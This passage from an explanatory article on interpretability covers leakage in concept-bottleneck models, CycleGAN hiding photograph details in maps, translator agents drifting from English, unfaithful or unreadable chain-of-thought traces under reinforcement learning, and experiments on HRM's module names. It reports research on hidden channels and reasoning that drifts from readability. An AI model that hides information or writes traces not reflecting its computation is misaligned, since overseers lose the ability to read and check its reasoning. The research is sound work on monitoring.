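Here *r* is the content of the side channel, which a correction does not change. The term trains the predictor to combine true concepts with the side channel. Without this term, a network with an equally large side channel hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the leaked information makes up for what the concept list omits. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

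He also checked whether the leaky network used the concepts the same way as the other network. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each predictor. The two lists shared 4.31 inputs on average, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky networks that started from different random weights, and 2.01 when he left out the extra loss. This is good evidence that training with corrections gives the concepts a sensible role. But the 500 unlabelled outputs could still have a large combined effect through many smaller weights, and the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that they did.

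Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that no network can fully explain its answers in terms of an incomplete list. The second claim is too strong, because when a predictor receives only hard concepts, they fully determine its answer, even though it may predict the wrong species. With a side channel, someone can look at all 22 concepts and still not know why the network predicted a crow. Leakage doesn't make the concepts a complete account of the decision, but it is useful if accuracy matters and the list has gaps, provided that corrections don't erase the leaked information and the predictor has been trained to handle corrections.

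### When corrections do harm

The two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, are too weak to guarantee safe corrections. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like.

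For example, suppose a network has to predict whether a bird wades, birds wade exactly when they have long legs, and "has long legs" is the only concept. The encoder sometimes gets the concept wrong, for instance when grass hides the legs. Whenever it does, the side channel carries a 1 and the predictor reverses the concept, so the network's answer is always right. Now suppose the encoder fails to detect a heron's long legs and an expert corrects the concept to yes. The side channel still carries a 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected concept and answers that the heron doesn't wade. Both conditions hold here, but they don't constrain how the predictor responds when one of its inputs changes and the other stays the same.

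Training with *L*_int would discourage this arrangement, but that term only covers cases where someone has corrected every concept. A person reviewing a network with hundreds of concepts will usually correct just a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. After training with *L*_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the sequences the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

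They then added a term that penalises any increase in loss when one more concept is corrected:

*L*_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This lowered the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with almost no effect on accuracy. The 51.4% figure overstates the harm, because a sequence counts as harmful even if it increases the loss by a tiny amount. But these are averages over many photographs, and the effect on a single bird could be much larger.

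Corrections did harm more often when the listed concepts left out more of what the answer depended on, which is also when leakage improves accuracy most. Corrections are risky if they overwrite leaked information, as with the robin's wings, or if they leave in place information that made sense only alongside the original error, as with the heron's legs. A network may pass a test in which someone corrects every concept and still get worse after the first two or three corrections.

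### A map with a photograph hidden in it

Leakage can also occur when the output is a whole picture. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two networks trained together with the CycleGAN method, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. One part of the loss rewarded realistic maps, and another compared each original photograph with the version rebuilt from its map. A real map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so it doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph exactly. Yet the second network reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey. The first network had encoded the details in the map as variations too faint to see. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed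 the rebuilt photograph almost as much as possible, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Like rounding a concept score, compression removes differences that people don't notice, so it can reveal whether the next network depends on them.

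## Messages and reasoning traces that change as training continues

In the CycleGAN experiment, a term in the loss kept the first network's message looking like a map, but designers often leave out such a term. They train a channel to carry ordinary English, then continue training while rewarding only the final result, and still call the channel English. A test right after the first stage may well support that label, but it is weak evidence about the channel after thousands of further updates, so people who rely on the label need to repeat the test as training continues.

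### Translators that stopped writing English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a case in which they could measure the change. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair together on captions of photographs, scoring only the German. The German translator learned to make the correct German sentence more probable, and the French translator received the reward

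reward = log *p*(correct German sentence | English message).

Each caption also had an English version, which they kept out of this training and used to check the message. They scored both translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training | English message | Final German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
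| Only the German translator trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained on the German result | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the photograph | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With no extra reward, the German translations improved by 8 points while the English messages lost 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", but the German translator still wrote that an older man was looking at the table. One pair of agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child", although no training text had linked the two words.

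This can happen because the reward doesn't depend on whether the message matches English usage. If the French translator writes "punk" for a child and the German translator learns to turn "punk" into "Kind", the reward is the same as it would be with "child". This is the same recoding and decoding as in the lamp panel example, with words instead of numbers. The reward also gives the agents no incentive to keep words that don't help the German translator, and they dropped many function words, such as the "to" in infinitives.

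However, the agents didn't need to abandon English to do well. Training the German translator alone produced 6 of the 8 points without changing the message. The extra rewards then improved the English and the German together.

The reward for fluency came from a separate language model, which scored how probable the message was as English. This reward can't check meaning, since "a punk is sitting on a rock" is fluent. The other reward came from a model that had already learned to match captions with photographs, which scored how well the message fitted the right picture. This ties the words to a standard outside the two agents. Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like "punk" for "child" when they used both rewards, but saw a few with the fluency reward alone.

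Most of the recovery in the English score came from the fluency reward. Adding the photographs raised the score by another 1.2 points, about as much as it varied between runs, although a statistical test on individual sentences favoured the version with photographs. Messages trained for fluency alone were slightly more fluent than those trained with both rewards but further from the correct English, so someone who checked only fluency would have chosen the worse translator.

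### Messages that nobody uses

In the translation game, the message was the German translator's only source of information, so a good German sentence showed that the translator was using it. In most systems the receiver has other sources, so good performance doesn't show that it uses the message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes *positive signaling*, in which a message correlates with what its sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which the message changes what the receiver does.

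Researchers found signaling without listening in a simple game. In each round, two agents saw new random payoffs for every combination of their actions, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. One agent's messages came to indicate clearly what it would do next, so an observer would naturally conclude that it was announcing its plans to its partner.

Lowe and colleagues then changed the messages and calculated how the receiver's choice of action would change. When each agent had four actions, the message made practically no difference in 97.9% of games. They also trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before delivery, so the messages could not help. The mutual information between a sender's message and its next action was 0.49 for these agents and 0.51 for agents trained with normal delivery.

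The correlation came from the network's architecture. The same layers fed both the action output and the message output, and training made those layers separate the games by the best action. A message output that was not itself trained also reflected this separation, with mutual information of 0.43. When separate networks produced the actions and the messages, the figure fell to 0.12. The receiver did not need the messages because it could predict its partner's action about as well from the payoff tables, which makes this a case of bypass.

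A correlation can also miss influence. Suppose a sender always truthfully announces "left" or "right", and the receiver's best reply depends on the payoffs in that round. Over many rounds, the receiver may choose each action as often after "left" as after "right", even though the announcement affects its choice every time. Lowe and colleagues recommend testing for influence by changing the message while keeping the rest of the round fixed. Switching off the channel is less reliable because, as with zero ablation, the unfamiliar input can cause failures.

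A claim that an agent is "listening" also depends on how the word is defined. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, counts a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. That definition may be reasonable for studying how agents handle language, but meeting it doesn't show that the message affected what the receiver did.

### What the name "thinking" could mean

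Many language models now write a long text before they answer, and people call this text "thinking", "reasoning" or a *chain of thought*. Each token that the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the text works like a message that the model both sends and receives. Training often follows the same two stages as with the translators. The model first learns from human writing, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for correct final answers. If *x* is the question, *z* the text before the answer (the *trace*) and *y* the correct answer, the expected reward is

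*P*(*y*|*x*) = Σ_z *P*(*z*|*x*) *P*(*y*|*x*,*z*).

A trace affects the expected reward only through how often it leads to the correct answer, so a readable trace and an unreadable one that lead to it equally often earn the same reward on average. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's first team for reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages traces that faithfully reflect how a model gets its answers.

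*State over Tokens* (2025) separates "reasoning tokens", which carry information from one step of the computation to the next, from "reasoning text", the same tokens as an English reader understands them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) prefers the name "intermediate tokens", much as McDermott preferred G0034 to UNDERSTAND.

People may conclude three different things from the name "thinking". The weakest is that the model answers better with the trace than without it. A stronger claim is that the model uses the trace's content. If a researcher changes "12 apples" in the trace to "15 apples", the answer should change to match. The strongest claim is that the trace includes everything that determined the answer. A trace can improve answers even if the model doesn't use its content, and a model can use the content while also doing work that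 the trace leaves out.

### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a trace can help even if it has no content. They trained a small model with 34 million weights to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10, such as 125, 341 and 644. With 12 numbers in the list, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and every time when it first produced a row of dots. On an easier task with pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without any trace, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps.

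The dots help because the model computes a hidden state at each one, and later tokens can use those states. One dot's state can hold the sum of the first and second items, another the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer can check each sum against the rest of the list. The answer then depends on calculations that nobody can read from the dots themselves.

Dots can replace words only if the calculations can run in parallel. Within a single pass, results move from lower layers to higher ones, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. When a model writes a result as a word, it can start again at the first layer with that result as input. A dot can't carry a result back this way because it is the same whatever the model has calculated. Dots therefore can't replace words on problems that need a long series of dependent steps.

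Learning to use the dots was also difficult. The model succeeded after training on a mixture of dots and written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. After training on dots alone, it did no better than when it answered immediately. When the steps in the written solutions depended on one another, it failed to learn to use the dots in 8 of 9 runs. Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from meaningless tokens on common tests.

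*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from filler tokens, such as dots or a row of numbers, without special training. Either kind raised DeepSeek's accuracy on a two-step question about letters from 61% to 70%. With 50 counting tokens, Kimi's accuracy at adding two recalled facts rose from 27.3% to 35.6%. The extra tokens helped only if they came after the question, which makes sense if the model uses them to work on the question.

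### Traces from the wrong maze

Ordinary prose is hard to check for mistakes, so *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used traces that a program could check line by line. The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Each line records that the algorithm has added a square to the list or finished with it, along with the distance travelled and an estimate of the distance left.

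Some models trained on correct traces. For others, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each trace described a search through a different maze, but they kept the correct final path. On mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, a model trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 83.3% for the one trained on swapped traces. When models were trained and tested on mazes with randomly placed walls, the rates were 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights.

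So models could do well at these mazes without a relevant trace. But the models trained on correct traces may still have relied on what they wrote, just as networks may rely on learned attention weights even where uniform ones would be enough. It is also unclear what the irrelevant traces contribute, though they may provide room for hidden calculation, as dots do. Consistency seems to matter too, because swapping only a few traces lowered accuracy, while swapping nearly all of them raised it again.

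The researchers also tested whether a longer trace means a model is "thinking harder". For the model trained on Wilson mazes, trace length had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of steps A\* needed, a measure of difficulty, on other Wilson mazes. The correlation fell to 0.02 on mazes with random walls, which the model had not trained on.

They then continued training with reinforcement learning and checked the traces at two later points. The table shows how often each model trained on correct traces found a valid path, and how many of those paths came with a valid trace.

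| Checkpoint | Wilson mazes: valid paths | With a valid trace | Random walls: valid paths | With a valid trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.9% | 97.1% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |

With random walls, the name "search trace" fitted most successful outputs at first but fewer than half by the end. The model also solved more mazes, so part of the fall could come from new successes with bad traces rather than from old traces getting worse. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all mazes with both a valid path and a valid trace, which was 46% at the start, 54% at checkpoint 70 and 39% at the end. New successes can therefore account for the first drop, but by the end fewer mazes had both than at the start, even though the model solved more.

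Reinforcement learning did not have this effect on Wilson mazes. One reason may be that these mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The checker rejects a trace if it leads to a different path from the model's final answer. In a maze with loops, the two paths can differ even when both are correct.

### How readable traces stay

Large models' traces are mostly prose, for which no such checker exists. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" from OpenAI's GPT-5. It proves that rewarding correct answers does not limit how far a model's language can move from human language, while training on written examples does, because the examples include the traces.

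They also prove that limiting this distance limits the reward a model can reach, and they suggest that readable traces may therefore reduce performance. The proof supports this less than it appears to, because their measure of distance covers answers as well as traces. A model that never gave a wrong answer would be infinitely far from human language on this measure, even if it wrote flawless English, because people sometimes answer wrongly. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people can't solve a problem, a correct answer after a humanlike but mistaken trace would mean that the words had changed meaning. But a model could instead write a new, correct argument in ordinary English.

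Training models to write readably has had mixed effects on performance. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning traces, and that penalizing the switching made the traces more readable but lowered performance. Rewarding the translation agents for good English improved both readability and performance.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or human-written solutions. To measure readability, they gave other small models part of a trace without the question and had them guess which answer it led to. Reinforcement learning produced harder-to-follow traces in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, and the pattern held when accuracy was matched. Before training, Qwen already gave the right answer 61% of the time but often went on to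 invent further questions, so it mostly had to learn when to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems.

That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three small models and one set of problems. The experiment also compares two kinds of training, not the same model before and after training. Training on clear human solutions may have made traces easier to follow, in which case those from reinforcement learning would look worse by comparison even if they had changed little. Another result fits the idea of private codes better. Llama or Gemma models from different training runs had more trouble following one another's traces after reinforcement learning than after training on human solutions, apparently because the runs had diverged.

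*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied about 84,000 traces from 12 larger models. It measured how often two weak models could solve a problem after reading part of a stronger model's trace. More accurate models tended to have less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for usefulness. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy and had the most useful traces. The models also differ in size and training data, so the correlation can't show that traces become less readable as any one model trains. A trace may also be readable but skip steps that a weak model needs.

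### Problems that need the written steps

The content of a trace matters a great deal for some problems, though the maze results might suggest otherwise. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million weights on artificial school mathematics problems with up to 15 operations. A typical problem is to find the total number of organs in a marsh, given the number of animals and the number of organs in each animal. In a correct trace, each sentence works out one quantity, and later sentences use the earlier results.

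| Traces used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 20 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Words shuffled in the first 10% of sentences | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| Words shuffled in the first 30% of sentences | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so traces from other problems were useless on the harder problems, the opposite of the maze result. One likely reason is that each operation needs the result of an earlier one, and dots can't replace that kind of work. A relevant trace helps (compare the first and last rows), and the help depends on the trace's content (compare the first and fourth).

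No trace from the models trained on shuffled traces passed the researchers' checker, because each began with a jumble of words and numbers. Yet the model trained with 30% shuffling was right three times as often on 15-operation problems as the model without traces. A trace can therefore carry useful information about a problem even if a person couldn't follow it as a derivation.

Editing a single step tests more directly whether a model uses that step's content, but, as with ablation, a null result is ambiguous. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the right answer from other steps after an important one was changed. A positive result is easier to interpret. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. It reports that replacing the state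 at an early step with the state from another problem produced that problem's answer in up to 90.1% of cases. By the fifth hidden step, the figure was 0.5%, so calling every position a "step" in the calculation would overstate the role of the later ones.

Even where the model needs the trace's content, the trace may not fully account for the answer. Puduppully and colleagues found that, for the model trained only on correct traces, 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations came with an invalid trace, rising to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

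An invalid reasoning trace may still accurately record what the model did. If a step uses the number of manatees when it should use the number of glands, and both happen to be 21, the mistake doesn't change the answer. The model may really have made that mistake, in which case the trace is accurate. A valid trace can also be misleading, because the model may have reached the answer through hidden calculations and written out the expected steps anyway.

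A trace with few unnecessary steps is also weak evidence of planning. The models rarely took such steps, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the models worked out in advance which quantities they needed. But every training problem asked about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues changed only the question in larger problems to ask about a different quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of those steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

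## One model under several kinds of evidence: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A written trace at least gives people something to check. Some newer networks do their intermediate work in hidden states instead, so people rely more on the names designers give the parts. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released one such network, whose parts have unusually definite names. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "high-level" module for "slow, abstract planning" and a "low-level" module for "rapid, detailed computations".

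The model, usually called HRM, has 27 million weights and learned each task from about 1,000 examples. It solved 55% of extremely hard Sudokus, 74.5% of large mazes and 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Other developers adopted the labels along with the design. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), which builds the design into a language model, describes the high-level module as "responsible for abstract planning" without further comment. Researchers have replaced, renamed, blanked and swapped HRM's two modules, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

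### Two states and an outer loop

HRM keeps two hidden states, *z*_L for the low level and *z*_H for the high level. If *x* is the puzzle, the low-level module *f*_L updates its state several times in a row:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*)

The high-level module *f*_H then updates once, using the result:

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L)

In the published experiments, the network makes two low-level updates for each high-level one. It runs this cycle twice, and an output layer then turns *z*_H into a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid. These six updates make up one *segment*. An outer loop runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the states where the last one ended. A separate output predicts whether the answer is right, and during training, the loop stops based on this prediction.

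The loss compares the answer with the correct one after every segment, so HRM gets more frequent feedback than a network that answers only once. But this is still an end-task loss, because it never scores *z*_L or *z*_H on planning or detailed work. The feedback reaches only the last update of each module, and training treats everything before that as fixed, a shortcut known as the *one-step gradient*.

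The two modules are transformers of the same size and design and differ only in their positions in the network. The high-level module runs half as often, receives the puzzle only through the low-level module's state, and supplies the answer. If one of them plans, it must have learned to do so because of these differences.

### The designers' own evidence

Wang and colleagues looked at how HRM's provisional answer changed from step to step. In mazes, it seemed to try several routes at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it filled in cells and later changed them, much like a search that backtracks from dead ends. In ARC puzzles, it made small corrections until the grid was right. They present these as first impressions and leave open which algorithm the network uses. The provisional answers also can't show what each level does separately, because each answer comes from combining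 both states in the high-level module.

Their other evidence is a comparison with mouse brains. It uses the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many independent directions a state varies in. If λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th direction, then

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

Four directions with equal variance give a PR of 4. If one direction has a variance of 97 and the other three have a variance of 1 each, the PR is 1.06. In the mouse cortex, areas that combine many kinds of information have a higher PR than areas that process touch or sight. Wang and colleagues measured the PR of both of HRM's states while it solved 100 Sudokus, and did the same for an untrained copy.

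| | Low-level state | High-level state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 30.22 | 89.95 |
| Untrained | 42.09 | 40.75 |

The high-level figure is about three times the low-level one, compared with about 2.25 times in the mouse. The untrained copy is a good control because it shows that the difference comes from training and not from the wiring alone.

Inferring a planning role from this difference is a reverse inference. Higher brain areas have a high PR, but other things could produce a high PR too. A state that only stores the current answer would vary in many directions, because 100 Sudokus have 100 different solutions. This would also explain why the high-level PR rose as the number of puzzles increased from 10 to 100, while the low-level PR stayed flat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is "correlational". They suggest a test that restricts the number of directions available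 to the high-level state, but warn that this could disturb training in other ways.

### Replacing the parts and training again

A researcher can also train a network from scratch without the part. Unlike in an ablation, the other components can then learn to work without it. As with uniform attention weights, a retrained network that does as well as the original shows only that the design didn't need the part. If the retrained network does worse, the part was useful for something, though not necessarily for the job in its name.

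ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried this in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that HRM performed well for its size, scoring 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings, and matched it when both used a single segment. HRM also does more computation per segment, which may account for some of its lead.

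The outer loop mattered much more. Accuracy rose by 13 points when going from one segment to two, and going from one to eight doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Training HRM to correct its earlier attempts therefore seems to have improved even its first attempt.

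ARC Prize also found that when HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the example pairs. It must have learned the rule for that identifier in training, so the high-level module isn't inferring the rule from examples while it answers.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) tested a version of HRM on Sudoku with the high-level module removed and the low-level one doubled from four layers to eight. It did as well as HRM or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They describe this version as HRM with only its low-level module. But the remaining module now also has to produce the answer, and since the two modules had the same design, "only the high-level module" would have been about as accurate a description. The experiment shows that one module can learn both jobs, but not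 that the low-level module of the original HRM was already doing them.

### New names for the two states

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built on these results to design a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has 5 to 7 million weights on most tasks and beat HRM on all of them, solving 87.4% of the hard Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes.

TRM keeps two states but drops the biological explanation for them. The old high-level state becomes *y*, the current answer, and the old low-level state becomes *z*, a working state that helps improve the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau renames them because the output layer can turn the high-level state straight into a filled Sudoku grid, while in the example shown, doing the same to the low-level state does not give the solution. The new names don't change the calculation, but they suggest different experiments. It is much easier to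 say what should happen if an experimenter replaces a network's current answer with the answer to another puzzle than if they replace its plan.

TRM also uses one network for both updates. The inputs distinguish them, because the puzzle is included when the network revises *z* and left out when it revises *y*. Sudoku accuracy was 82.4% with two separate networks. Sharing the weights raised it by 5 points and halved the model's size, so the two updates evidently don't need separate modules.

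Having two states mattered more. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that accuracy fell from 87.4% with two states to 71.9% with one and 77.6% with seven. The proposed explanation is that a network with one state has to store its answer in the same place as its working, and that there is no reason to split the working into several parts.

### Sudden solutions

On average, HRM's answer gets closer to the solution bit by bit, as might be expected if it planned its way through a puzzle. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found a different pattern in single Sudokus. The error dropped quickly at first, stayed at about the same level for many segments, and then either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it. To see how both can be true, suppose that each of 100 puzzles has 30 wrong cells until the network suddenly solves it, and that a few more puzzles are solved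 in every segment. The average number of wrong cells falls smoothly, although no puzzle improves gradually.

On many failed puzzles, the state settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. In one case Ren and Liu mapped in detail, the wrong answer broke fewer Sudoku rules than the answers around it, so small changes would have increased the number of broken rules before reducing it. HRM also had trouble with puzzles that were almost finished. When Ren and Liu removed one row, or just one cell, from a completed grid, the model often found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes it never found the right answer. It kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time.

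Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning, and they improved its accuracy by letting it make more guesses. One method was to relabel the digits, for example by swapping every 3 with every 7, which leaves the puzzle's logic unchanged. Running the model on nine relabelled copies and taking a vote raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy reached 96.9% when they also included votes from different stages of training and added some easier puzzles to the training data, without changing the two modules.

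This is good evidence against steady, step-by-step deduction. The failures on nearly finished puzzles are weaker evidence, because HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and the failures disappeared after it also trained on partly solved copies. "Guessing" is also a label, and it doesn't describe how the network gets from a blank grid to a nearly correct one in a few segments. Ren and Liu treated each segment as a single operation, so their results concern the whole model and don't show which of its two states, if either, does anything like planning.

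### Blanking, freezing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the states separately in the HRMs that Wang and colleagues released. They set a state to zero, stopped it from changing, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct cells for Sudoku and the share of valid paths for mazes. Without intervention, the shares were about 80% for Sudoku and 92% for mazes.

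| Intervention | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | less than 1 | −38.5 | 4.5 at most |
| Another puzzle's state, fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Another puzzle's state, last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

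In Sudoku, zeroing either state throughout did equal damage, which on its own would suggest that the two states matter equally, but swapping in states from another puzzle showed a clear difference. When the network was given another puzzle's high-level state, its answer moved towards that puzzle, and it even overwrote some of the digits printed in its own grid. After a swap in the last segment, only about 12% of cells were right, roughly what random digits would score. After a swap in the fifth segment, the network had eleven more segments to recover, and the low-level module received the correct puzzle at every update, but the answer still mostly matched the wrong state.

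Freezing the states gave consistent results. Freezing the high-level state near the beginning lowered the score by 9.1 points, freezing it later lowered the score less, and freezing the low-level state made almost no difference at any point. Copying a later high-level state into an earlier segment of the same puzzle raised the score slightly, by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and copying an earlier one into a later segment usually lowered it by a similar amount. So in Sudoku the high-level state holds the developing solution, as we would expect from Jolicoeur-Martineau's name.

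Mazes are harder to interpret, because zeroing did the most harm when applied to the high-level state, while swapping did the most harm when applied to the low-level one. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state holds the route while the network works it out, and that the high-level state matters mainly when the network writes the final answer. That would explain why swapping in another maze's high-level state has almost no effect until the last segment, since the network has time to replace it before then.

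It is less clear that the low-level state carries a *route*. In Sudoku the answer moved towards the other puzzle, but for mazes Rodrigues and Kang report only that valid paths disappeared. A low-level state that encoded another maze's walls, rather than its route, could have the same effect. Zeroing this state probably did so little because the low-level module receives the maze at every update and can rebuild an empty state, whereas a complete but wrong state may lead to a wrong answer.

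The model also solves the two tasks at different speeds. After the first segment, 24.7% of mazes had a valid path. This rose to 88.7% after the second and then levelled off near 93%. Freezing either state after that had little effect because the model had little left to do. A researcher who relied on freezing alone would have found no role for either state in mazes.

### Probes that read both states

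Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on both states. The probes detected whether a digit broke the rule for its row with 88.3% accuracy from the high-level state and 88.2% from the low-level state. The accuracies for columns and boxes were just as close. The probes therefore didn't detect the difference between the states that the swaps had revealed. Removing the direction that a probe had used hurt the model's performance no more than removing a random direction, so the model apparently didn't depend on that direction.

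Some of these accuracies are close to what a probe would score by always giving the more common answer. Probes for whether a Sudoku cell was correct scored 82.5% and 83.3%, and about four fifths of the cells were correct. Probes for whether a maze path was valid scored 95.7% and 92.1%, and about 93% of the model's paths were valid. If a probe has learned little beyond how common something is, removing its direction will have little effect.

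Removing a single direction out of 512 is also a mild intervention, and the network may store the same information along several others. Rodrigues and Kang therefore used a sparse autoencoder to make a larger intervention. Removing its 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. They take this to mean that the computation is spread widely across the state. It could also mean that the most active features are not the most important ones.

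### Whether the high level is more global

"High-level" suggests that one module deals with the whole problem while the other handles local details. To measure this, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to a state at one position, such as a single square of a maze, and calculated how much of the resulting change stayed near that position. They tested HRM and TRM on mazes, Sudoku and ARC puzzles.

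If the usual reading is right, changes to the high-level state should spread further than changes to the low-level state. In all six combinations, they stayed at least as local. The difference was largest for TRM on mazes, where 58% of a high-level change stayed within one square along the path, compared with about 3% of a low-level change. An even spread would have left 2.6% there. HRM's high-level changes did spread more widely when the researchers followed them into the next cycle.

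Another of Miyanishi and Morimura's measurements favours the original names, at least for HRM. For extremely small changes, the low-level module was more local, with 33% of its influence staying at the same position in mazes, compared with 22% for the high-level module. Sudoku showed the same pattern. Which module is more local thus depends on how large the disturbance is and how long the researcher waits before measuring its effect. They note that a module's label does not determine how far its updates reach across the puzzle.

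### Does the second state matter?

The retraining experiments seem to conflict on whether two states are better than one. ARC Prize and Ge and colleagues found that a single-state network matched or nearly matched HRM. Rodrigues and Kang trained a single-state transformer that solved 51.4% of the hard Sudokus, slightly more than HRM did in their tests. An ordinary transformer without the outer loop solved fewer than 1%. But when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed one of TRM's states, its score fell by 15.5 points.

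Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found an even larger loss in November 2026. Their plain single-state version of TRM solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. This is *overfitting*, in which a network does well on its training examples but hasn't learned something that works on others. They argue that TRM's slow state *regularises* the network, or makes overfitting less likely. Because only the slow state reaches the output, the network can't immediately pass on what it has just computed.

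They supported this by building the slowness into a single state. Each entry *s* of the state moves only part of the way towards the network's latest output *o*:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* *o*

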